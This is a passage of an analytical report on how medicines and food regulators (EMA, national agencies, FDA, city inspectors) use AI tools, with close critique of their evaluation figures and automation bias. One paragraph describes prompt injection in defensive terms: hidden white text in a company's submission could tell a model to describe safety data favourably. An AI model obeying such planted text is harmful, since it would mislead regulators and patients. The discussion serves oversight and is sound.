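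EMA's *Scientific Explorer* (2026), a question-and-answer document, explains how the tool works. An OpenAI language model in EMA's secure cloud answers a fixed set of questions about each letter, which staff wrote and tested beforehand. Assessors can search these answers, the full text of the letters or the administrative data on the procedure, and then open the letters themselves. EMA stresses that the AI generates no text for use in the procedure. It trains users before they start and strongly advises them to check the source documents. Since March 2026 the tool has also covered the public reports in which EMA explains its assessment of new human medicines.

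To test the model, staff from EMA and national agencies extracted the same information by hand from a set of documents and compared the results. They combined two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of extracted items that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of the items in the documents that the model found. The combined figure, the F1 score, is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The F1 scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, which EMA takes as a sign of high precision and reliability. But a tool with an F1 of 0.89 could extract nothing false and still miss about 20% of what it should find, or find everything and get about 20% of its extractions wrong. Assessors who open the source letter, as EMA advises, would notice false extractions but not missing ones, because they never open a letter that doesn't come up in the search. Searching the full text helps if the assessor thinks of a word the letter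 contains.

EMA does not give the number of documents in the test. Staff reworded low-scoring questions. If they then scored the new wording on the same documents, the model would probably do somewhat worse on other letters. The test covers only the software, not whether it helps assessors. EMA could test that by giving two groups of assessors the same ten questions, letting only one group use Scientific Explorer, and counting how many relevant letters each group finds.

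A mistake here would usually do limited harm. An assessor who misses a precedent may give a company advice that contradicts what EMA told a competitor, which is unfair and can be expensive. But the assessor still has the company's own evidence to consider.

### Tools for side effects and for office work

EMA's *2024 AI Observatory* (2025) lists 27 tools, 13 at EMA itself and 14 at six national agencies. Five of EMA's tools were in production, and their work was close to clerical. Two handled invoices, one removed personal data from comments on EMA's website, one copied database entries into templates, and one compared companies' leaflets and labels with the approved text.

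The tools closest to scientific judgement were still pilots, and most of them dealt with medicines already on the market. ERATO helps staff screen the scientific literature for safety signals (hints of a possible new side effect), and MNEMOSiNE helps them decide which signals to review first. AERGIA automates the adjudication of adverse reactions, and EurEKA extracts known side effects from product information. EMA describes each tool in a line or two, without giving accuracy results or saying who confirms the output.

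Sweden's Medical Products Agency put a model called PhaVAI triage into production to sort side-effect reports. It picks out reports that arrive marked as non-serious but that an assessor is likely to upgrade to serious. This is a sensible use, since a misclassified report could otherwise wait in the wrong queue. But automation bias could be hard to detect here, because the model predicts what assessors will do and its predictions may influence them.

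In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 reports marked non-serious, 300 should be upgraded to serious. The model flags 240 of them, or 80%, and assessors who read every report with equal care find the other 60. If the assessors come to trust the model and skim the reports it doesn't flag, they might find only 20 of those 60. The agency's records would then contain 260 upgrades, 240 of them flagged by the model, so the model would appear to have caught 92%. Its measured performance would rise only because assessors had missed 40 serious reports. An agency can avoid this by having someone read a random sample of unflagged reports without knowing how the model classified them.

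PhaVAI belongs to AI@MPA, a web-based toolbox that the Swedish agency has shared with other EU regulators since 2024. One of its tools, M-RECON, finds European and American guidance and earlier assessments similar to a given document. Another compares draft packaging with existing packs so that pharmacists and patients do not confuse two medicines. According to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), the agency added SCHEMA and REGULUS in 2025. SCHEMA maps molecules by structure so that assessors can apply safety data from known substances to a new one. REGULUS is a generative tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions. Among the tools EMA has named, it is the closest European counterpart to Elsa.

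The Finnish agency, Fimea, was planning a tool to search both confidential and public documents. It would answer questions and provide links, and staff would have to rely on the linked documents, not the model's answers. This rule is stronger than advice to double-check, because assessors who follow it must open a source before they can cite it. However, they could still read only the paragraph the link leads to.

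Denmark's medicines agency listed a project called PHAIR, which combines national health registries, patient records and reports of side effects, starting with Covid-19 vaccines. It also listed deploying Meta's Llama 2 model on its private cloud, with intended uses including document search and help with writing. Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, which is responsible for vaccines and other biological medicines, had a project that uses a language model to extract medical information for safety monitoring. Staff at the Dutch agency were grouping the passages in public assessment reports that describe uncertainties. EMA gives no stage of development for the national projects outside Sweden, so some may never have got beyond an experiment.

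### EMA's principles for using language models

EMA and the Heads of Medicines Agencies, the body through which the national agencies cooperate, issued their guiding principles on LLMs in August 2024 for staff across the network. The principles contain no binding rules for assessors. EMA describes them as "high-level recommendations", and much of the wording is "consider" or "should".

This makes sense because the agencies use different tools and employ their own staff, and a detailed rule written for the chatbots of 2024 would already suit current tools poorly. Busy staff would also probably stop following an order to verify every sentence. The disadvantage is that nobody can establish afterwards whether an assessor was sceptical enough.

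The principles tell staff to avoid automation bias by reviewing all LLM output for truth, reliability and fairness, and to adjust the extent of the review to the use. Assessors have to decide whether a task is straightforward and low-risk, or sensitive and dependent on expert knowledge. EMA sets no minimum check for either, and assessors save themselves time by choosing "low-risk". They may also not see the risk at the start. EMA's own example of a severe error is a summary or translation of a meeting about a contract dispute that turns criticism into support, and many people would regard summarising a meeting as routine. Edits meant to improve style can also change the meaning of a text. EMA has said it is considering using LLMs to make its guideline on cancer medicines more readable, according to Citeline's *EMA Explores Using AI Language Models To Refine Oncology Guidance*. If a model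 changed "should" to "may" in a sentence about control groups, the change would look stylistic, but companies developing cancer medicines would plan their trials by the new wording.

For summaries, EMA advises staff to restrict the model to the files provided and ask it for exact quotations. Checking a quotation can reveal an invented finding, but is less useful when a true sentence is taken out of context. A model might correctly quote a study report as finding no serious liver problems in the first 12 weeks, while the next sentence describes four cases by week 24. The assessor has to read the text around the quotation, but EMA doesn't ask for a record of whether anyone looked it up. EMA also advises staff to ask the model to confirm its own answer. This is weaker advice, because a model that has misread a table may well misread it again. EMA's *4 principles for safe and responsible use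 of LLMs* (2024), a factsheet for staff, combines this advice with a recommendation to cross-check the answer against other sources.

The advice on disclosure applies to text that is "mostly the result of an LLM". The full principles recommend that staff consider disclosing such text, while the factsheet instructs them to disclose it. A label would warn the next reader. But because "mostly" refers to quantity, an assessor could write nine pages and let a model write the one paragraph on liver toxicity without the advice applying.

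Another recommendation, that staff avoid plagiarism by redrafting any output that is new information to them, makes this worse. Someone who does this conscientiously may reasonably feel that the text, now in their own words, is no longer the model's. Rewriting a sentence does force a person to think about it, and they may spot a mistake, but they can also reword a false claim without noticing that it is false.

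EMA's advice on computer code is sounder. It warns that code which runs without an error message may still have faulty logic, and tells staff to review and test it. For example, a program could run without errors while counting every patient who dropped out of a trial as free of side effects.

The principles also warn that hidden text in documents can change a model's behaviour when someone copies it into a prompt. The factsheet shortens this to advice to copy only from trusted sources. Assessors would struggle to follow that advice, because their main sources are documents from a company that wants approval, and they cannot avoid using them. White text on a white page could instruct a model to describe the safety data favourably. This is unlikely to be common, because a company that tried it would risk its reputation with every regulator.

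Finally, staff should report severely biased or erroneous outputs to the appropriate team. These reports would help with repairing tools but, like the staff accounts of Elsa, they leave out errors that nobody caught. EMA lets each authority consider how to collect the reports, and its 2025 observatory report does not include a count of them.

By November 2025, EMA had begun a staff campaign on AI literacy that builds on these recommendations. General training reached the rest of the network in early 2026, partly because the EU AI Act requires it.

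### The workplan to 2028

EMA and the national agencies plan their AI work together. HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026), the first annual revision of their workplan, sets these dates for tools and guidance:

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2026 | Launch of SPC Reader and SPC Search, for the official product information that doctors use |
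| Last quarter of 2026 | Start of a common framework for sharing AI tools |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Wider Scientific Explorer; deployment of AI assistants |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Revision of the principles on LLMs |
| First quarter of 2028 | Revision of the framework for AI tools |

If the agencies keep to this order, assessors will receive the new assistants before the new principles. The August 2024 text still seems to be in force. The update log on EMA's *Artificial intelligence* page lists no new version up to November 2026, but it does not track edits to linked documents.

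The assistants are based on 61 possible uses of AI that the national agencies collected in workshops during 2025. The agencies sorted these into drafting and summarising, validation and quality assurance, finding information, and a mixed remainder. For drafting and quality assurance, EMA intends to provide a library of validated prompts that any agency can reuse. This is better than leaving each assessor to improvise, since experts can test a prompt once and improve it for everybody, but it also spreads their oversights. For example, a shared prompt limited to serious adverse events would leave out mild but very common ones in every country that used it. In June 2026, EMA told industry representatives that work on these functions was still going on (EMA, 2026).

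The workplan also covers the submission of individual patient data, a less conspicuous item that may matter more for independent checking. FDA reviewers have this data and can rerun a company's analysis. EMA's human medicines committee has been piloting the approach, and the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group wants to move to systematic submission between 2026 and 2028 for medicines authorised across the EU. An assessor who doubts a summary could then count the patients directly instead of checking the summary against the company's tables.

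### Regulators outside the European Union

The International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), a forum where medicines regulators exchange experience, discussed several members' AI tools in 2025. According to EMA, they included a chatbot that serves as the first point of contact for clinical trial applications and an AI-assisted tool for structured assessment of the quality of generic medicines. The generics tool is closer to the core of drug review than nearly anything on EMA's own list. Assessors must judge whether a generic's ingredients, manufacture and stability are acceptable, and a structured tool could direct their attention to some questions at the expense of others. EMA does not say which agency uses the tool or who checks its output. At ICMRA's summit in October 2025, members recognised that they need common principles for the ethical use of AI in their work.

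Regulators' announcements about AI often concern AI that companies use rather than AI they use themselves. In June 2026 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2026) announced a "sandbox" in which companies and researchers will test up to five AI approaches to predicting how medicines behave in the body. MHRA wants to find out how reliable such tools are and whether they can support decisions about the safety of new medicines. Its assessors may therefore one day have to weigh a prediction from one of these tools, but the scheme provides no evidence about the software they use to read applications.

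### Comparison and gaps in disclosure

The European and international entries below rest on EMA's documents. "Not given" means that EMA has not included the information there.

| Regulator and tool | Task | Stage of review | Human check | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: Elsa | Summaries, drafts, data analysis | Most stages | FDA says experts verify the output | Mainly usage figures |
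| EMA: Scientific Explorer | Finding precedents | Scientific advice, new applications | Users should open and verify the source | F1 of 0.89 to 0.94 for extraction |
| EMA: ERATO, MNEMOSiNE, AERGIA (pilots) | Screening literature, ranking signals, adjudicating reactions | After approval | Not given | Not given |
| Sweden: PhaVAI triage | Flagging reports likely to be serious | After approval | Assessors decide on the upgrade | Not given |
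| Sweden: REGULUS | Processing documents, answering questions | Several stages | Not given | Not given |
| Finland: document search | Answering questions with links | Several stages | Staff rely on the source, not the answer | Not given |
| Denmark: PHAIR | Analysing health records and side-effect reports | After approval | Not given | Not given |
| Unnamed ICMRA member | Structured assessment of generics | Application review | Not given | Not given |

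A gap in the table can mean that a tool or test does not exist, or that the agency has not disclosed it. For EMA's safety tools, the second is more likely. The network adopted a catalogue of its AI tools in 2025 for internal use. In its public report for that year, EMA named only Scientific Explorer and the Swedish toolbox, but it also mentioned literature screening and the triage of safety reports among the uses in the catalogue. Outsiders cannot tell whether ERATO and AERGIA are now in daily use, have new names or ended as pilots.

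In 2025 the agencies were still collecting ideas for software designed to draft assessment reports, and in mid-2026 they were still working on it, so its absence from the lists probably means that few assessors had it. Some may have drafted reports with a general chatbot instead. EMA was already piloting one for its staff, called ChatGPT@EMA, when it compiled the 2024 list.

The evaluation cells are probably empty for different reasons. Sweden's agency presumably tested PhaVAI before relying on it and has the results. But EMA lists methods for validating and auditing AI in regulatory assessment among the areas where EU-funded research still needs investment, which suggests that for some tools there is no proper test to publish.

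EMA's account of ICMRA doesn't identify which regulators use the tools it describes, so it can't be used to tell which tools any one country in the rest of the world has. Health Canada and Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency observe a joint EMA-FDA group on AI in safety monitoring, so they are following the subject, but this doesn't show whether, or how much, they use AI themselves. That is also unclear for Switzerland, Australia, Singapore and China.

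## AI in food safety: import screening, inspections and risk assessment

FDA was ranking food imports by computer more than a decade before its drug reviewers had Elsa. Food agencies have therefore had time to collect results from inspections of shipments and kitchens, which show whether the risk scores were right. These records are limited because officials mostly inspected where the scores were high.

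### How PREDICT scores a shipment

FDA screens imports with a system called PREDICT (Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Targeting). About 15 million food shipments a year reach more than 300 US ports, from up to 125,000 foreign facilities. FDA physically inspects less than 1% of them, according to workshop slides from AFDO (2026), an association of food and drug officials.

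The importer's broker sends the shipment's details to US Customs and Border Protection, which passes the data on FDA-regulated products to FDA. Each product counts as a separate "line". A flow chart in FDA's *Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Targeting (PREDICT)* (2014) shows that food is screened twice. A food-defence team first checks the advance notice of the shipment, and PREDICT then helps staff judge whether the product may enter the country.

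PREDICT uses conditional rules. A rule might add points if the manufacturer failed a salmonella test in the past year. The rules draw on the product's risk and the history of the companies involved, including laboratory results, refused shipments, recalls and inspections. Several rules can apply to one line. *Final Admissibility*, a poster by FDA staff and contractors (Parcover, Konduri and colleagues), explains that the system combines their results into a raw score, converts the score into a percentile and compares it with a threshold that depends on the type of product.

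Suppose a line of frozen shrimp has a higher risk score than 83% of comparable lines. An FDA entry reviewer looks at it if the threshold for seafood is the 80th percentile, but it can go straight to the distributor if the threshold is the 85th (both thresholds are invented). If the percentile compares a line with other recent ones, the threshold sets the share of lines reviewers see, not how much risk the agency accepts. Reviewers would still see about the same share in a year with twice as much contaminated shrimp.

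The reviewer sees the importer's data beside the risk score and decides what to do with the product. But many lines never reach a reviewer. In a privacy assessment of PREDICT, FDA (2026) confirms that it releases lines with relatively low risk "without further review". FDA told Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that these automatic releases rose from 26% of entries in 2014 to 62% of lines in 2016, after Customs introduced a new data system. These figures don't separate food from FDA's other products.

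No human is in the loop for these lines, so no official sees the score or can defer to it. Staff make the decision in advance when they write the rules and choose the threshold. An omission error at that stage affects every similar shipment until somebody changes the rule. According to Parcover and colleagues, staff reassessed the thresholds once a year, and changes then had to wait for the directors of the product centres.

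In its privacy assessment, FDA answered "No" when asked whether PREDICT uses AI, although FDA's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools* describes the system as using data mining and pattern discovery. The label makes little difference to a reviewer deciding whether to trust a score, but it could matter a lot legally, because a policy that covers only AI might not apply to the system that screens every food import.

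### Evaluations of PREDICT

GAO's *Imported Food Safety* (2016) analysed FDA's data for fiscal years 2012 to 2014 and concluded that PREDICT was generally working as intended. Food with higher scores was more likely to be physically examined, which shows only that staff used the scores. It was also more likely to violate safety standards or labelling rules, which is better evidence because it means the scores helped predict risk.

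This still doesn't show how many bad shipments had low scores. Reviewers chose which lines to examine, and any low-scoring line they examined was probably chosen for another reason. Officers may also search harder when they know a shipment scored high. If so, some of the extra violations came from the extra effort, and the score would seem more accurate than it was.

FDA had done its own evaluation of PREDICT in 2013 and made 24 recommendations. By the time of GAO's report, it had fully implemented 15, partly implemented six and not implemented three, citing a lack of resources. GAO asked for a timeline for the rest, and later accepted FDA's explanation that the new customs system had made some obsolete. One of the unfinished recommendations was for a way to test new rules on live data before relying on them.

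FDA never implemented GAO's other recommendation, which was to document how it finds the public information, such as newspaper reports, that PREDICT uses. In 2019 the agency wrote a procedure for routing such information once staff had it, but the procedure explicitly did not cover how they should gather it. A newspaper report of contaminated cheese abroad might therefore raise a firm's score only if someone happened to read it.

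Parcover and colleagues also found no auditing protocol to ensure that rules were up to date and performing as intended. They compared PREDICT's recommendations with officers' final decisions on devices, cosmetics and dietary supplements from May to September 2021. PREDICT's F1 score, the combined measure of precision and recall that EMA used for Scientific Explorer, was typically 0.6 to 0.7. They then trained random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees, on the previous 36 months of decisions. The best versions improved the F1 score by 10% to 25.7% on average.

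However, the officers had seen PREDICT's recommendation before deciding. An officer who deferred to a wrong recommendation would make the old system look better, and a new model trained on that decision would learn to repeat the mistake. A fairer test would use laboratory results, which do not depend on what the officer believed.

### The seafood pilots

FDA used laboratory results in its work on imported seafood. It chose seafood because more than 90% of the US supply comes from abroad and because it had found safety problems in various imported products, according to FDA (2022). In the first phase of this work, in 2019, FDA tested whether machine learning could help. In the second, from February to July 2021, it added the predictions to the import systems to inform sampling decisions. In the third, which began in August 2022, it tested whether it could run its own models, according to the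 trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

These models predict whether a supply chain will violate the limit for a particular hazard, such as harmful bacteria or unapproved antibiotics. They use boosted trees, in which each new decision tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Charts show staff which features raised or lowered a prediction, which gives them some reasons to weigh along with the number.

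In 2023, FDA's *Needle in a Haystack*, a set of slides, compared predictions with results from samples that staff had collected without the models' influence. The first three columns of figures below come from those slides. The last is a calculation from them. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *b* the share of all samples in violation and *h* the share of flagged samples in violation, the model must have flagged a share

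*f* = (1 − *a* − *b*) / (1 − 2*h*)

of the samples, and the share of violations it caught is *f* × *h* / *b*.

| Model | Accuracy | All samples in violation | Flagged samples in violation | Violations caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, imports | 73% | 3.4% | 5.5% | about 43% |
| Toxic elements, imports | 78% | 11.4% | 18.3% | about 27% |
| Spoilage, imported seafood | 73% | 4.6% | 11.3% | about 71% |
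| Antibiotics, imported seafood | 91% | 4.4% | 11.1% | about 15% |
| Domestic inspections | 83% | 3.0% | 7.9% | about 44% |

All five models beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Flagged samples were 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to be in violation as samples in general, which would help an agency that can test very few shipments. But the antibiotics model, which had the highest accuracy, apparently missed about 85% of the violations. Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare, because a program that cleared every one of these samples would have been right 95.6% of the time.

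The spoilage model also shows why laboratory tests of software can mislead. On historical data, 22.4% of the samples it flagged were in violation, twice the share in the field. The model had not necessarily become worse. On historical data it caught 74.3% of violations and correctly cleared 72.2% of good samples. If 4.6% of samples are in violation, as in the field, those rates imply that

(0.743 × 0.046) / (0.743 × 0.046 + 0.278 × 0.954) = 11.4%

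of flagged samples will be, almost exactly what FDA found. The historical test set must simply have contained more spoiled fish.

A later version of FDA's *Needle in a Haystack* reports that when field staff saw the predictions, results were as good as before or better, which FDA credits to human knowledge. This is encouraging because it suggests that officers added something to the model's predictions. Separate figures for the predictions they followed and those they rejected would make the evidence stronger.

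FDA also claims that the models kept 13.6 million people from harm. It based this estimate on 175 violative samples, found mainly because of the models, that represented 68 million kilograms of food. It assumed half-kilogram servings and that one serving in ten would make someone ill. That illness rate is far too high for many violations, and the slides give no source for it. The slides also value the food at $7.3 million, or 11 cents a kilogram, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

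The design of the third seafood phase was the most useful part of the work. FDA planned to collect 2,000 samples in four equal groups: shipments flagged by both PREDICT and the new model, by PREDICT only, by the new model only, and by neither. The officers collecting the samples would not know which group a shipment belonged to, so they could not search harder because of a score. Testing the group flagged by neither would show what both tools miss. However, FDA's slides associate this group with expert knowledge. If officers picked its shipments because they suspected a problem, the results would overstate the risk in ordinary low-scoring seafood. The later slides combine the field results without giving separate figures for the four groups.

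### The feedback problem

If an agency mostly inspects shipments that its model scores as high-risk, its records fill up with violations by firms that already had high scores, and it learns little about the rest. The next version of the model is then trained on these records. A bad exporter with a low score can keep that score for years because nobody collects the sample that would raise it.

Omission errors are much harder to discover than commission errors. If a risk score is too high, an officer opens a container of safe shrimp and the importer complains about the delay. If the score is too low, contaminated shrimp can reach consumers without being inspected. A few may fall ill, but most will never report it, and investigators can rarely trace a single case of food poisoning to one shipment.

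Machine learning can reduce the problem. According to FDA's later slides, 35% of the supply chains that its models predicted to be in violation had never been sampled. The models inferred the risk from similar products, places and firms, giving officers a reason to look somewhere new. But the models also predicted that about 92% of import lines would be free of violations, and sampling only the flagged lines cannot test that prediction.

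An agency can estimate how much contamination its risk scoring misses by inspecting some shipments at random, whatever their score. Suppose, using invented figures, that it releases a million low-scoring lines a year, of which 1% are contaminated. If it examines none of them, its records will show no contamination. Examining 2,000 chosen at random would uncover about 20 contaminated lines, enough to estimate the true rate at roughly 0.6% to 1.5%, or 6,000 to 15,000 lines a year.

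Random inspection finds fewer contaminated shipments than targeting high-scoring lines, but it shows how often the other lines are contaminated. If 5% of high-scoring lines are contaminated, the same 2,000 examinations would have found 100 bad shipments there instead of 20. A manager judged by the number of violations found will therefore be tempted to cut the random sample first. The sample also has to be truly random, because if officers can replace a distant warehouse with one near the office, the estimate will represent only the shipments that are convenient to examine.

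### One-day inspections

According to FDA (2026), its pilot of one-day inspections covers human and animal food, biologics, medical products and clinical research. It excludes higher-risk and more complex facilities. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026) described the pilot more narrowly, as a scheme for drug factories. FDA's announcement mentions risk-based criteria but not AI. However, Makary said at a conference the same day that "our AI" was identifying the low-risk sites.

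The agency had completed about 46 visits by late April 2026. Most found nothing that required action, but some lasted longer than a day because investigators had noticed something significant. Richardson and Snow (2026), in *One Day at a Time*, pointed out that this could mean the AI had chosen the facilities well, or just that low-risk facilities rarely have problems. The sample is also small. Even if all 46 visits had found no problems, about 6% of such facilities could still have serious ones.

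A short visit can also miss problems. An investigator might inspect a bakery's production line and a few recent records but not reach a problem in the allergen-cleaning logs from March. FDA says that data from the visits can help it target future oversight. If it treats the bakery as clean, the bakery's risk score could fall and its next visit could be short too.

FDA was developing measures of the pilot's success, including how long visits last and how often investigators extend them. But investigators extend a visit only when they notice a possible problem, so a low extension rate could mean clean factories or hurried inspections. FDA could find out which by choosing some low-risk facilities at random for a full inspection by staff who have not seen the risk scores.

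Makary argued that the pilot's shorter visits let FDA inspect more places, which makes the public safer overall. He may be right, because a short visit to a factory that would otherwise have waited another five years is better than none, and a score that selects such factories is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The argument fails if short visits replace full inspections that would have taken place anyway. FDA says it does not intend them to.

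### Foreign inspections and the outbreaks of 2026

FDA often does not inspect food facilities outside the United States. A 2011 food safety law called for the agency to visit foreign food facilities 19,200 times a year. It made 1,024 visits in 2025, about 5% of that number, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by HealthDay (2026). Since 2009, FDA has inspected 7.6% of the foreign facilities that supply 90% of the country's produce shipments, and about 2% of those in Mexico.

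The shortfall predates Elsa and the staff cuts of 2025. GAO had earlier found an average of 917 foreign inspections a year, according to Bloomberg Law, and FDA replied that it sets its own targets by the number of investigators available. *FDA Completed Just 5% of Foreign Food Inspection Target* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that each foreign inspection costs about $38,700. FDA has asked Congress for $9 million more and for the power to charge fees that could raise $71 million. Spending all $80 million on foreign inspections would pay for about 2,070 more, and the agency would still reach only 16% of the goal.

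Donald Prater, FDA's acting deputy commissioner for food, told the Post that inspections are "not a good proxy for our overall oversight activities". The agency also tests produce at the border, reviews importers' records and uses AI to guide its work. Prater's point is reasonable, because a well-chosen laboratory test may reveal more about a crate of peppers than a visit to the farm six months earlier.

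AI can only help choose which places to check, and inspectors still have to check them. The models also learn from inspection results, so each year of few inspections leaves them with less data. A model trained without inspection reports from a region must estimate the risk there from other evidence.

Two outbreaks brought these figures into the news. In one, 12,883 people in 21 states fell ill with cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection caused by a parasite. Investigators linked the outbreak to iceberg lettuce from Taylor Farms de Mexico, whose Mexican operations FDA had not inspected for seven years. In the other, salmonella in jalapeño peppers sickened nearly 500 people. Mexico's government says there is no clear evidence that either outbreak began there. Investigators found the parasite in a wastewater tank and a drainage ditch, but this does not establish how the lettuce became contaminated.

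Neither HealthDay nor IBTimes UK reports that a risk score or an AI tool contributed to either outbreak. The microbiological models that FDA described in 2023 were designed to predict harmful bacteria, not this parasite. To show that AI contributed, one would need to know what score the lettuce received, whether a person saw it and what that person would have done without it. FDA does not release PREDICT scores to the public.

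### City restaurant inspections

City health departments have a simpler task than FDA because they know where every restaurant is and usually visit all of them eventually. Chicago had about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food establishments when its data team built a model to predict critical violations, the kind most likely to make people ill. The model's inputs included each restaurant's past violations, the time since its last inspection, nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints, and recent temperatures.

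The city tested the model on inspections from September and October 2014, which staff had carried out in their usual order. It compared the actual results with what staff would have found if they had visited the same restaurants in the order the model suggested. They would have found critical violations about a week earlier on average, and 69% of them in the first half of the period instead of 55%. The total would have been the same, because the model only changed the order of the visits.

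Vinesh Kannan, Matthew Shapiro and Mustafa Bilgic questioned these gains in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), the first independent analysis of the system. One problem is that the model's inputs included which inspector would make the visit, and some Chicago inspectors recorded critical violations far more often than others. A model with this information can perform well by scheduling the strict inspectors' visits first. The city would then record violations sooner without getting better at identifying dirty kitchens.

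The same problem could affect FDA's food scores. The agency is moving routine domestic inspections to the states, according to National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026). If one state's inspectors are stricter than another's, a model trained on their reports may rate factories in the stricter state as riskier even when conditions are the same.

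A pilot in Boston provides better evidence of what inspectors do with a ranking. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2024), by Edward Glaeser, Hyunjin Kim, Michael Luca and colleagues, evaluated the pilot and compared a simple algorithm based on past violations with a more sophisticated one that also used Yelp reviews. Both predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors' usual choices did, and the simple one provided much of the benefit.

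Yet the city's decisions did not improve. Inspectors were allowed to depart from the ranking and often did, partly to serve the department's other aims. For example, an inspector might reasonably visit three restaurants on one street instead of crossing the city for the one at the top of the list. But the overrides did not improve results, even on those other aims. The researchers also interviewed 55 departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to decide.

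This is the opposite of automation bias. It resembles algorithm aversion, though inspectors who ignore a ranking to save driving time don't necessarily distrust it. The setting probably matters too. A Boston inspector had years of experience with the same restaurants and lost nothing by ignoring the list. An import reviewer has a few minutes to assess a container from a firm they may never have heard of, so a high override rate in one job is weak evidence about the other.

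Inspectors may also be right to resist a ranking. In *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (2019), Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho re-examined a well-known claim that Yelp reviews could predict unhygienic restaurants in Seattle. Of about 13,000 inspections, the original study used only the 612 with extremely good or bad scores. On the full data, reviews did not significantly improve the predictions of a model that already included the restaurant's inspection history.

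In a second paper that year, *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho found that using consumer reviews to target inspections could disproportionately single out Asian restaurants. If diners are quicker to write "dirty" about a noodle shop than about an equally clean burger bar, the model directs an inspector to the noodle shop. Inspectors often find something wrong, so the visit appears to confirm the prediction, while the burger bar keeps its good record because nobody inspects it. They also tested a statistical method of removing the bias and found that it can work poorly when the groups differ a lot in the data used for prediction.

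### Chemicals in food and the European agencies

Some food safety work involves reading studies, and the risks there resemble those in drug review. Under a process that FDA completed in May 2026, an AI tool called WILEE (Warp Intelligent Learning Engine) helps find signs that a chemical already in food may be harmful. Mondaq's *Rethinking The Pantry* (2026) explains that FDA scientists sort through these signals and use a separate tool to help rank chemicals for a full assessment. The ranking does not determine whether a chemical is safe, but scientists will be slower to assess a chemical if the first search misses the one study that should worry them.

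FDA also uses AI to help assess from published research whether one substance is more toxic than another. Steven Musser, a senior food scientist at the agency, said at the 2026 conference that AI might report 100 papers finding a substance dangerous and three finding it safe, without accounting for the quality of the studies (Skadden, 2026). The answers can also change from one query to the next. FDA has built a system called REN Bench to check language models' output against its own data, which should help more with factual errors than with poor judgement about evidence.

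Musser also described a shrimp pilot that looks for patterns suggesting fraud or adulteration, and said inspections driven entirely by AI remain theoretical. The agency maintained this position in its November 2026 update on its food programme. Under a companion update, staff can use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, according to National Law Review.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives scientific advice and does not inspect imports or restaurants, so its interest in AI has centred on finding and handling evidence. A roadmap it published in 2022 proposed using AI, in cooperation with human experts, to search for studies, screen them and extract their data. The main danger is therefore that a tool omits a relevant study, and accuracy tests can measure how often this happens. EFSA can check for such errors more easily than an import agency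 can, because another scientist can repeat a literature search years later, when an imported shipment would no longer be available to test.

The UK's Food Standards Agency took an approach closer to Chicago's. In a transparency record published in 2022, it described a tool that predicts the hygiene ratings of food businesses, so that local councils can first visit those most likely to break the rules. Council officers still decide which businesses to inspect. British rules also call for a first inspection of every new food business, normally within 28 days. Where councils do this, officers also visit businesses with excellent predicted ratings, and the agency can find out if a prediction was wrong.

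## How accurate AI tools are on review tasks

Automation bias leads to a wrong decision only when the tool is wrong, so the danger depends partly on how often tools err on review tasks. Most public evidence comes from retrospective tests, in which researchers run a language model on material that people have already labelled and count how often its answers match the labels. In these tests, models find most of the relevant papers in a literature search, sometimes more than human screeners do, but they are much less reliable at answering questions from a long document.

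### What 98% accuracy can hide

FDA officials told the 2026 conference of food and drug lawyers that AI-assisted redaction had reached 98% accuracy, according to Skadden. The tool blacks out confidential commercial information in documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. FDA hasn't published how it measured accuracy, and it's unclear from the term "AI-assisted" whether staff had already corrected the output.

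It is also unclear what the 98% refers to. FDA receives about 12,000 requests a year, according to *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026). If the figure refers to whole requests and the tool handles all of them, about 240 a year would contain an error. If it refers to passages, a request with 500 passages would have errors in about ten of them.

Even when the unit being counted is clear, accuracy is a poor measure of a tool's performance if the important cases are rare, as with FDA's antibiotics model for seafood. For redaction, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of confidential passages that the tool finds, and precision is the share of blacked-out passages that are confidential. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 passages are confidential, and three tools are each 98% accurate.

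| Tool | Confidential passages found | Confidential passages missed | Public passages blacked out | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 10 | 190 | 95% | 50% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| C, which blacks out nothing | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0% | – |

Each tool makes 200 mistakes, but tool A would release ten confidential passages and tool C would release all 200. An official who reads only the blacked-out passages could not tell A from B, because half of the passages each tool blacks out should have been left visible.

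Real tools can have the same weakness. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of software for keeping medical guidelines up to date, describes SemRep, a language-processing program from the US National Library of Medicine. In answering clinical questions, SemRep correctly rejected 98% of irrelevant items (its specificity), and 88% of the items it picked out were correct (its precision), but it missed 60% of what it should have found.

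### Finding papers and extracting their data

A database search on whether a food chemical harms the liver may return thousands of titles and abstracts. Someone has to screen them, read the promising papers and copy out the results. Researchers usually test a model on this work by comparing the papers it selects with those a human team kept for a published review.

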